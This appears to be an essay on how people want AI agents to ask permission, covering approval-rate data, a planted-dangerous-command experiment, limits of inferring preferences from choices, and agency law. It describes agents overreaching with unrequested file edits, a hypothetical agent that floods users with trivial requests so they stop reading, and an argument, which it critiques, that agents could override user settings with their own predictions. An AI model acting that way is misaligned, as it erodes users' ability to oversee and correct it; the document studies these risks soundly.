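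The interviews are better evidence, because they show both attitudes in one person. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that following the reasoning too closely turns a user of AI into a maintainer of it. The same person wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active and how the agent was using files. An agent could satisfy both wishes by saying little while it works and keeping a record that is easy to search later if a problem comes up.

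Initiative has the least evidence of the three. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 13.4% of the free-text answers asked the AI for ongoing monitoring, reminders or help, such as keeping track of someone's health. These answers named the task, so they don't show whether people would want an agent to find new tasks for itself.

Reactions to small, unrequested actions suggest that disclosure affects how people feel about an agent's initiative. When OpenClaw planned the students' schedules, it also saved a file to their folder, and 8 of the 20 said this surprised them. One complained that the agent had created the file without mentioning it. A practitioner in the other study found that an agent with full permissions sometimes created extra files and edited a project's README, its introductory document. Neither study examined whether people would have minded if the agent had told them first.

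None of these studies asked the same people the same question about autonomy again later, and none compared two wordings of it. They therefore can't show how consistently people would answer questions about agents, or whether asking what to "allow" rather than what to "forbid" would change their answers, as it did when Americans were asked about free speech. Answers differed between open and closed questions, and between general and specific ones, which gives some reason to expect that wording matters, but these comparisons involved different people and different questions.

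### What the usage figures record

Programmers rarely refuse an agent's requests. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% to 3%.

Kiro's figure is almost identical, at 97.1%. Giri and Raina report that in the same week, Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a command). Users refused 2.9% of those requests, which works out to 0.46% of all tool calls, or about one in 220.

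Many users let their agents act without asking permission. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions and 13.4% of Kiro command-line sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

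The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely than prompts. They may well do so, but a plan also covers more. Suppose that a user objects to any single action with probability 3%, and that a plan contains 16 actions. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

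Someone who judged plans and single actions by the same standard could therefore produce both figures. The number 16 is only an illustration, and real objections would not be independent. A user may also reject a plan just to ask for changes before the agent has done any work. So the gap is weaker evidence of inattention than it appears.

As people gain experience with an agent, they let it run with full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions or more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work in response to a message), while more experienced users did so in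 about 9%.

The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users were probably unusual from the start, so part of the rise could reflect who keeps using the product that intensively rather than changes in individual habits.

People can also approve actions they didn't ask for. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and had a model grade how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions are unusual, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. People who choose manual approval may also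 do riskier work, which could explain some of the difference.

### Testers and a planted command

An approval in a log doesn't show whether anyone read the request. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

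Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, so most were recognizable as dangerous. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have harmed them. They may also have assumed that a prepared environment was safe, which would make them less careful than someone with a real database to lose. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. The 13.6% may therefore not reflect what programmers do at work, although it is hard to believe that nearly all of them read every prompt closely.

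The decline over the session also needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If its timing depended on how many prompts a tester got through, the testers who saw it late may have been those who clicked through quickly and would have missed it early as well.

### Which figures can be compared

Setting the surveys beside the logs makes people look inconsistent, but few of the pairings hold up.

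| What people say | What users do | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 47.7% of practitioners say they read requests carefully (Salerno and colleagues) | Approve 97% of prompts (Anthropic; Giri and Raina) | Similar people and prompts, but a careful reader might also approve 97% |
| 60% to 63% rarely or never let agents run unattended (Stack Overflow) | Start 25% of Claude Code sessions with prompts bypassed (Anthropic) | Similar people, but one figure counts people and the other counts sessions |
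| Many adults want to share tasks such as finance and health with an AI (Wheeler and colleagues) | Approve nearly all coding actions | Different people and different tasks |
| Students want to approve an email before it goes out (Pochampally and colleagues) | No matching figure | The logs come from coding tools |

The share of programmers who bypass prompts can differ greatly from the share of sessions in which prompts are bypassed. If a tenth of programmers always bypassed prompts, the rest never did, and each person in the first group ran three times as many sessions as everyone else, a quarter of all sessions would bypass prompts. Some imbalance of this kind is likely, because in Anthropic's February figures the people with the most sessions were also the most likely to approve automatically.

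The approval rates leave out sessions in which the agent didn't need to ask. The 97% figure excludes users who bypass prompts, and it includes users with broad allow rules only when a request falls outside those rules. Users who still receive many prompts may be more cautious, or they may not have found the setting that reduces them.

The best comparisons use answers from the same people. Salerno and colleagues asked one group of practitioners several questions about attention. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully; 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Someone who watches for unusual requests and skims the rest could truthfully report both close attention and skimming. But a company that asked only about "close attention" would get a more favorable result than one that asked about reading.

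### Why people approve so much

Even after these allowances, programmers approve more readily than their stated caution suggests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, the same loss of attention that practitioners described to Salerno and colleagues. One practitioner said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

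The tester experiment only partly supports fatigue as the explanation. Testers seem to have paid less attention as the prompts accumulated, but about 83% of those who saw the dangerous command early still approved it. If everyone had stayed as alert as they were at the start, about 17% would have stopped the command instead of 13.6%. Most of the misses need another explanation, such as habits from earlier work or having nothing to lose.

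Users may instead have learned that most actions are safe. When Kiro's team tested its automated reviewer inside Amazon before launch, the reviewer allowed roughly 97% of the actions it checked, referred about 2% to the user and blocked fewer than 1%. If those judgments were sound, a user who checked every request carefully could also have approved about 97% of them.

Reading every request may not be worthwhile. If reading one properly took ten seconds and one in 10,000 were dangerous, catching the dangerous one would take about 28 hours. That would be worth it to stop a request that would destroy a company's customer records, but not to prevent damage that would take an afternoon to repair. Practitioners say they make roughly this distinction, with 76.6% reporting that they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others.

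Learning would also explain why testers missed more commands late in a session, because by then they had seen dozens of harmless prompts. Giving testers a break would help to distinguish learning from fatigue, since tired testers should catch more commands afterward, while those who had concluded that the prompts were harmless should miss as many as before.

The rise in interruptions doesn't fit either explanation especially well, and suggests that experienced users supervise in a new way. Anthropic describes them as letting Claude run and intervening only when needed. Among the practitioners, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. A programmer who works this way might approve every prompt and still monitor the agent closely.

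Some of the increase may be a side effect of turning prompts off, since a user who receives no prompts can object only by interrupting. People also interrupt to give feedback on the work, which has little to do with catching dangerous actions. This style of supervision also depends on being able to undo what the agent does. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can take back an email that a professor has already received, so the same person could sensibly run a coding agent with no prompts and insist on approving every message to a client.

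Finally, users may really come to want less confirmation. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted slightly more automation of it (0.16 points on the 0-to-4 scale, after adjusting for trust and other factors). But they may have tried AI because they were already enthusiastic about automation.

Defaults make the longer-term figures harder to interpret. The February study was done before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic notes that automatic approval may have risen partly because users, as they got to know the product, configured it to match their preference for more independence. In the logs, someone who wanted more independence on the first day but took two months to change the setting looks the same as someone who spent those two months learning to trust the agent. Data on what new users said they wanted before they saw the default would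 help distinguish the two, but the published figures from Anthropic and Kiro don't include it.

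## Inferring what users want from their choices

An agent could try to infer what its user wants from a record of the user's approvals instead of relying on a setting. Economists and computer scientists have developed methods for this, all of which assume something about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the agent can infer the wrong preference even from a long and accurate record.

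### From choices to preferences

Computer scientists call the method inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each outcome, and finds behavior that scores well. The inverse method starts from the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Economists use nearly the same method, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two fields share a mathematical framework but use it for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under a different policy, while computer scientists want to automate skills such as driving without programming every step.

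The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people tend to choose what they prefer and make fewer mistakes when the difference matters more to them. For an email approval, let *v* be how much the user prefers sending the message to not sending it. The model then gives

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*βv*)),

where *β* measures how reliably the user acts on the preference. At *β* = 0 the user approves at random, and at a high *β* they almost always pick what they prefer.

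Suppose a user approves 97 of 100 similar messages. These choices are most likely if *βv* = ln(97/3), or about 3.5, but they don't determine *β* and *v* separately. The user could have a mild preference and act on it reliably (*v* = 0.35, *β* = 10), or have a strong preference and click carelessly (*v* = 35, *β* = 0.1). The choices fit equally well with the absurd explanation that the user wants none of the messages sent and reliably does the opposite of what they want (*v* = −3.5, *β* = −1).

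A more realistic problem is that people make systematic mistakes. A user who approves out of habit will approve the disastrous message as readily as the routine one, and under noisy rationality each click counts as further evidence that the user wanted the message sent. After forty approvals and no refusals, the best estimate of *βv* is infinite unless the designer adds an assumption about which values are plausible.

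### Why behavior alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, so behavior alone cannot rule out any preference.

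Three of their explanations fit any behavior whatsoever. For a user who approves every message, they would be:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| To approve every message | Always does what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Approves whatever they want |
| To refuse every message | Always does the opposite of what they want |

A sensible observer might instead say that the user wants good messages sent and bad ones stopped, but that they quit reading the prompts after about the tenth.

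Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and the three in the table contain little else, so they are about as short as possible. The sensible explanation also has to specify which messages are bad and how the user's attention fades.

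Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that sensible explanations are longer, and they call this a conjecture. They do prove, for any reasonable programming language, that every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and the planner reverses those wants. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't even establish whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it. A wrong guess could also do serious harm. For any course of action the agent picks, some reward function consistent with the record of the person's choices makes that course at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

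More data would not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict the person perfectly. An agent could know for certain that its user will approve the forty-first email without knowing whether the user wants it sent. The result is harmless if the agent only needs to predict approvals, but it matters when the agent uses those predictions to decide whether to stop asking.

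### Assumptions that would help

People regularly infer what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake, which the paper calls normative assumptions. In one of its examples, a poker player, Alice, holds a full house and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. In this hand the two motives are opposites, but either would lead her to call. Seeing how Alice reached her decision would help, since estimating the odds from the cards suggests the first motive and watching Bob's manner suggests the second. It would also help to see what she does when she knows Bob's cards, although an observer would still need some assumptions to interpret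 that.

A designer of email agents could assume that nobody wants to send a confidential file to the wrong client. The designer could also assume that a decision made after opening a draft is better evidence than one made half a second after the prompt appeared, or that a user who approves a message and immediately tries to recall it has made a mistake. These assumptions are reasonable and would exclude all three explanations in the table. But they come from the designer's knowledge of people, and a designer who is wrong about a particular user can't discover that from the approvals alone.

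Researchers have tried more specific assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some seemingly irrational behavior as the result of imperfect memory. Such a model could help interpret the choice of a user who approves a second invoice because they forgot the first. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier findings that explicitly modeling people's biases can improve inferences about what they want. It also warns against discounting every answer given in a situation that invites bias, because some people avoid the bias. For example, an agent that ignored every approval after the tenth prompt of the day would also discard approvals from days when the user was still reading the prompts.

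Users of a new product are also still learning what suits them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner who over time does about as well as if they had known the best policy from the start. In general, an observer can recover the learner's favorite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. An agent might learn that a user prefers to approve client emails one by one, but not whether their second choice would be approving a daily batch or no approval at all. If the learner is noisily rational, the observer can recover more, because the learner's mistakes then carry information about how much they dislike each alternative.

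Users' beliefs also make it hard to infer their preferences from their choices. One user may approve a risky command because they don't mind the risk, and another because they believe the software would have blocked anything dangerous. They would react very differently if they found out that the software blocks nothing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that nobody can recover both preferences and beliefs from behavior without strong prior assumptions, which are hard to verify.

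### Five dangerous prompts in a thousand

Approvals are especially weak evidence because most requests should be approved. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones has an approval rate of 99.5%, just half a percentage point below that of a user who approves everything without reading it.

Real users also refuse harmless requests, perhaps because they dislike the wording of a draft, and this can remove even the half-point difference:

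| Reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, refuses only danger | 995 | 5 |
| Reads nothing | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reads everything, also refuses 25 harmless drafts | 970 | 5 |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 970 | 0.15 on average |

The last two people have approval rates of 97%, the same as the measured rate for programmers. A 97% approval rate can therefore result from close supervision or from almost none.

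The user who approved forty emails in a row provides even less information. If each request has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, a perfectly careful reader would approve all forty with probability 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. That probability would fall below 5% only after about 600 requests.

The two readers differ only on the five dangerous requests, so only those requests can distinguish them. But if the agent could identify those requests, it would have less need for the user's review. Anthropic's test avoided this problem by planting a command. A company could do the same with paying customers, but users who discovered that some prompts were fake might take the real ones less seriously.

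*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes training a small model on each user's past approvals and refusals, so that the agent interrupts less as it learns which kinds of action the user consistently approves. Unlike an "always allow" rule, what the model learns could generalize to similar actions and fade over time. This is reasonable for users who read the prompts before answering. But the model would look most accurate for a user who approves everything without reading, because predicting "approve" would always be correct, and the agent would then stop prompting the user who had been checking least.

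Learning from approvals could also teach an agent to overreach. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had set standing rules approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of these people may not have minded the overreach, but an agent that learned from their approvals would treat none of the 133 as a mistake.

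### Choices compared with written instructions

Choices are much more informative when someone has selected the options to reveal preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared such choices with written instructions in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose lotteries for them, and then made 13 new choices between similar pairs. Their bonus could depend on the AI's choices, which gave them a reason to write good instructions, and they could look back at their earlier choices while writing.

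Two of the first 13 pairs were easy, because one lottery was clearly better. Five were hard, with options that were closer in value or more complicated. The other six tested for well-known departures from standard economic theory. For example, many people take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Under the theory, their preference should not change, because the second pair only divides every probability in the first by four.

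Ellis and Huang then had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, predict each person's new choices from different kinds of information:

| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically reliable but small, about 0.4 questions per person. Compared with knowing nothing about the person, instructions added six points and choices added nine. People don't always repeat their own choices between lotteries, so even a perfect model of someone's preferences would score below 100%. A standard economic model of risk-taking fitted to the same 13 choices scored 75%, which suggests the AI was using the choices about as well as it could.

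Two hard choices, or two from the group that tested the theory, were enough to match the instructions, but two easy choices were not. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so the answer reveals little about the individual.

The instructions that the AI wrote scored almost as well as the choices themselves, and the difference was not statistically significant. Preferences of this kind can therefore be put into words, but people had trouble doing it. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. Because the AI wrote from each person's choices, the result supports summarizing behavior in words, not replacing it with a better-written statement. The result also depended on which model wrote the instructions. When the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions scored 71%, no better than people's own.

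The averages hide large differences between people. Choices were the better predictor for 46% of people, instructions were better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people who often departed from standard theory, perhaps because their preferences were harder to describe.

People were poor judges of which method suited them. When asked to pick one of the two AIs to act for them, 56% picked the better one, excluding people for whom the two tied. This was not distinguishable from guessing. With roughly 195 people in the comparison, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 63%, so some people may have had a slight sense of which was better. Most chose the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

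### What carries over to agent autonomy

The difficulty of writing instructions probably carries over to preferences about autonomy, which have at least as many parts as preferences about lotteries. A user who writes "check with me about anything important" leaves the agent to decide what counts as important. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveler asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington without thinking to rule out nonrefundable tickets or extremely long layovers, and gets a ticket with both.

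The finding about easy choices also applies to most approvals, which are easy. Approving forty routine emails may reveal less about a user than two hard decisions, such as whether to send a blunt but accurate reply to an angry client, or whether to offer a discount that would keep a customer but exceed the usual limit. An agent learning from choices should look for cases where reasonable users would disagree.

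The three-point advantage of choices is less likely to carry over to approval prompts. In the experiment, people saw two options side by side, with the average payment and other statistics for each, and no option preselected. They took a break after every six questions. An approval prompt usually shows a single action, appears while the user is doing something else, and is easy to dismiss, so the user may not notice the feature that would have changed their answer. Participants also made both sets of choices in one sitting, so the results don't show whether choices predict what someone wants months later.

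Ellis and Huang also judge instructions by how well they predict later choices. If someone wrote "avoid big risks" and then took one, the instruction counted as wrong, even if the person would have been glad for the AI to follow it. This standard makes sense for small lotteries, where there is little reason to distrust the choice. But when a tired user responds to a fortieth prompt, the instruction may be a better guide to what they want than the choice. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices differ, for instance because of impatience or a wish to look good.

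Tests of agents can avoid this problem by specifying the user's preferences in advance. The benchmark *PrefIx* (2026) does this for preferences about confirmation, transparency and initiative, such as wanting the agent to confirm every individual action. Researchers can then check whether the agent follows these preferences, but they have no such specification to check against for a real user.

### Predicting which data people will share

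A study of data permissions comes closer to what agents do. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. The assistant requested specific data in scenarios from eight areas of life, ranging from entertainment to finance. Participants could always share the data, share it but be asked again next time, refuse but be asked again next time, or never share it.

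Participants' answers varied between areas and were fairly consistent within them. They chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. About 85% of participants either allowed every request or refused every request for entertainment and smart-home devices, compared with only 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. People were least consistent in areas where a mistake could cost them money or expose their passport. Some of that variation is sensible, since a person might share a savings goal but not a social security number. An agent could learn those differences if it looked at the type of data as well as the area.

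Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict the answers. It gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, their background and attitudes, and suggestions based on people who had answered similarly. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions from the person and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks.

A program that always predicted "share" would have been right 69% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were permissions. That is slightly better than the system did without a history, but the program would have missed every refusal, while the system caught about 69% of them. With a full history, the system still wrongly predicted permission for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, or about 350. Restricting it to its most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but those covered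 only about a quarter of requests.

The test also left out every answer that included "ask me next time". On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so they asked the assistant to check again in more than half of their answers. That is the most important answer to predict for an agent deciding whether to interrupt its user. The 85.1% measures how well the system tells yes from no once someone has decided they don't want to be asked.

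These data are answers to scenarios, not observed behavior. Participants knew they weren't sharing a real passport number, and Wu and colleagues had warned them that the assistant might request unnecessary data. People might be more careful with their own data, or less careful when they have to answer a prompt to finish a booking. Even in the study, when participants mistakenly believed that the task required a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that perfectly predicted their answers would share the same unnecessary data.

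### When the interface drives the behavior

Companies that run recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, have long inferred preferences from behavior. They mostly predict engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, and treat it as a sign of what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

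In their model, a person has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, the thoughtful side wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side can still keep the person there, with probability *p* for each further item. If each item is worth *v* to the thoughtful side while it is interested, and the time is worth *W* elsewhere, then

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

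expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. With no impulsive pull (*p* = 0), the person views five items on average and gains 5 units. A platform could double the session to ten items with content that holds the person's real interest for longer (*q* = 0.9), which would raise the gain to 10. It could also reach ten items with more tempting content (*p* = 5/6), but the gain would fall to zero. If the content became any more tempting, the person would stop visiting.

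The platform in this model is meant to make its users happy, but it fails because it misreads their behavior. But the model depends on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, that the thoughtful side's preferences are the real ones. This is plausible for junk food, but less so for someone whose thoughtful side keeps them from enjoying anything.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between Twitter users' behavior and their stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers collected the ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's picks only 0.06 standard deviations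 higher than the recent tweets overall, and rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's picks also expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it mostly removed tweets from the other political side, and hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, so a platform with more to choose from might do better. The result also doesn't show that users misreported their wishes, since they may sincerely prefer not to hear from their opponents.

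Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, make a similar distinction for generative AI between the long-term preferences people express and the immediate desires they often regret. Their survey of American users found that people mainly valued AI for practical purposes such as finishing tasks and learning. Pressing "approve" has an immediate appeal because it makes the prompt go away. If a company redesigned its prompts and approvals rose, it would face the same puzzle as the platform, because the new prompts might explain the actions better or might just make the "approve" button easier to press.

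The problem gets worse if the company feeds the new approvals back into the agent. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that relying only on passive behavior can trap recommender systems in degenerate loops. An agent could enter such a loop if it dropped the prompts that its user always approves. The user would then have fewer chances to refuse anything, and the record would seem to support acting without asking even more strongly.

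### Agents that change the people they learn from

An agent's actions can also change what its user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of decisions so that a person's reward function can change over time and the AI can influence that change. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob would score this −100, but it would turn him into a believer, and after that he would score it +100 each time.

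Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over three steps, converting him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone yields 0, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term engagement have roughly this objective. They also prove that, in a broad class of simple cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change a person who would give higher scores on average after the change.

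Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case, but if he already believed the theories when training began, the system would work to keep him believing them, even if he later started to have doubts. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either, because some influence increases the reward immediately. For example, a misleading headline gets a click right away and loses the reader's trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious of their own proposals requires the system to do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every version of the person, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that requirement.

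The same incentive could arise if a company trained an email agent to maximize approvals over several months. A user who reads every draft will refuse some of them. If the agent began by sending many trivial requests, the user might stop reading and approve nearly everything afterward. Training would then reinforce this behavior, even if nobody had planned it and the agent had no representation of the user's attention. This example extrapolates from a mathematical model, though Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery by chatbots trained on human ratings may have a similar origin.

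An agent's influence on its user's preferences isn't always bad. An agent that drafts well for months gives its user a good reason to want fewer prompts, which also changes the preference the agent learns from. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that a system in regular use can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should limit how it does so. One limit they propose is that the person, looking back, should still endorse the way things went. They offer a framework without experiments, and measuring that endorsement would be difficult because people readily defend choices they never made.

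Their framework also separates the agent's actions from the interaction design, which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. The agent's training determines its actions, while designers and institutions control the interaction design. A company that recorded both could better tell why approvals rose. If the agent had been proposing the same kinds of email all along and approvals began rising on the day of a redesign, the redesign would be the likelier cause, and the agent would have little reason to start asking for approval less often.

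## A setting as a report, a permission and a commitment

Suppose an agent could work out from past approvals exactly which emails its user wants to send, but the user has set it to ask before sending. Whether the agent may send them without asking would still depend on what the setting is for, and one setting can serve as a report, a permission and a commitment.

As a report, "ask before sending email" describes what the user wants, accurately or inaccurately. As a permission, it lets the agent draft emails freely but send them only after the user approves. The permission is in force if the user has given it and has not withdrawn it, even if it doesn't accurately describe what they want.

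As a commitment, a setting lets the user settle later decisions in advance. "Never email clients" and "always send client email without asking" both settle every future question about client email. "Ask" firmly limits the agent but leaves the user to decide each time.

Instability harms reports, permissions and commitments differently. If a user would have picked another option on a differently worded screen, the setting is a bad report, and the agent learns little from it. A permission stays in force after the user's wishes change, so the agent may go on using authority the user would no longer give. For a commitment, the timing of the instability matters. People often commit themselves because they expect to want something else later, so a later change of mind is no objection to holding them to the commitment. But if the wording of the screen decided which rule they chose, it binds them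 to a rule they would otherwise not have chosen.

### The argument from instability

The research on constructed preferences suggests an argument that agents need not honor settings at all:

1. A setting has authority over an agent only because it accurately reports what the user wants.
2. People's answers to such questions change with the wording, the menu and the default, so many settings are not accurate reports.
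3. Many settings therefore lack authority, and an agent with better evidence of the user's wishes should act on that evidence.

Evidence from other kinds of choice gives the second premise good support, but nobody has tested it directly on settings for agents. If it holds, an agent that predicts a user's approvals better than the user's settings do would seem to have strong reason to follow its predictions.

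But the argument also undermines the agent's predictions, because approvals depend on how a prompt is worded and how tired the user is. If instability removes the authority of a setting, it should also remove the authority of a preference inferred from forty clicks, which would leave the agent with no basis for acting. A defender could reply that authority comes in degrees and that the agent should follow the more accurate source. That reply still needs the first premise, the weakest part of the argument.

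### Why an inaccurate report can still bind

In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Of those who read the results of each treatment as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the same results as death rates. A patient who refuses surgery after hearing the death rates might well have accepted it after hearing the survival rates. This is a good reason to explain treatments better, but it doesn't give the surgeon or anyone else the right to override the patient's refusal.

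Instructions to a human representative work much the same way. Someone selling a house might tell a broker to accept nothing below $400,000. The figure may be as arbitrary as the prices Ariely's students gave for a keyboard, and on another day the seller might have said $390,000. A broker who accepts $395,000 because he believes the seller would be content with it has disobeyed an instruction, even if his belief is correct.

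The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which judges often follow, summarizes American law on such relationships. It calls the person who gives the instructions the principal. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has expressed, that the principal wishes it to act. The agent must also comply with all the principal's lawful instructions. The rule makes no exception for instructions that the principal gave in haste or would have worded differently a week later.

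An AI system isn't an agent in this legal sense, so the rules are useful only as a comparison. The first premise is also partly true under them, because authority depends on a reasonable belief about the principal's wishes. If the seller had written $40,000 by mistake, no sensible broker would sell at that price. But the broker has to rely on a reasonable reading of what the seller expressed, whether or not it matches a stable preference.

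Under the same rules, circumstances can end an agent's authority if they should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree, but they can't create authority without some expression from the principal. That expression also authorizes acts that are necessary or incidental to the goal, even if the principal never mentioned them. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts, gives the example of asking a mechanic to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need separate permission to pick up a wrench, but the request doesn't authorize opening a research laboratory for new braking technology.

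An AI agent designed this way could act more cautiously based on an inference about what the user wants, but it would need an instruction before acting with more autonomy. If a user with an "always send" rule suddenly began recalling messages, the agent could reasonably stop and check. But it would have to keep asking a user with an "ask" rule, even if that user approved every request.

There are practical reasons to want this difference. The user is responsible for what the agent does and usually can't inspect the inference behind it. Errors may also go unnoticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect when they hand over a task. The failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. If an agent relies on complaints to correct its guesses, its most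 serious errors may therefore be the least likely to be corrected.

### What an untouched default can authorize

The comparison with consent also supports the other side. Consent binds because a person understood what they were agreeing to and agreed, and a user who never opened the settings page may have done neither. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that act inside a user's online accounts, proposes that users should know which agent they are authorizing, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, which actions it may take and which of those need separate confirmation. Very few people could meet that standard for a default they had never changed.

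Agency law has a similar requirement when a principal consents to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, such as taking a commission from the other side. The consent counts only if the agent deals fairly and discloses every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. Most settings don't involve disloyalty, but the rule shows that a yes from an uninformed person doesn't always count as consent.

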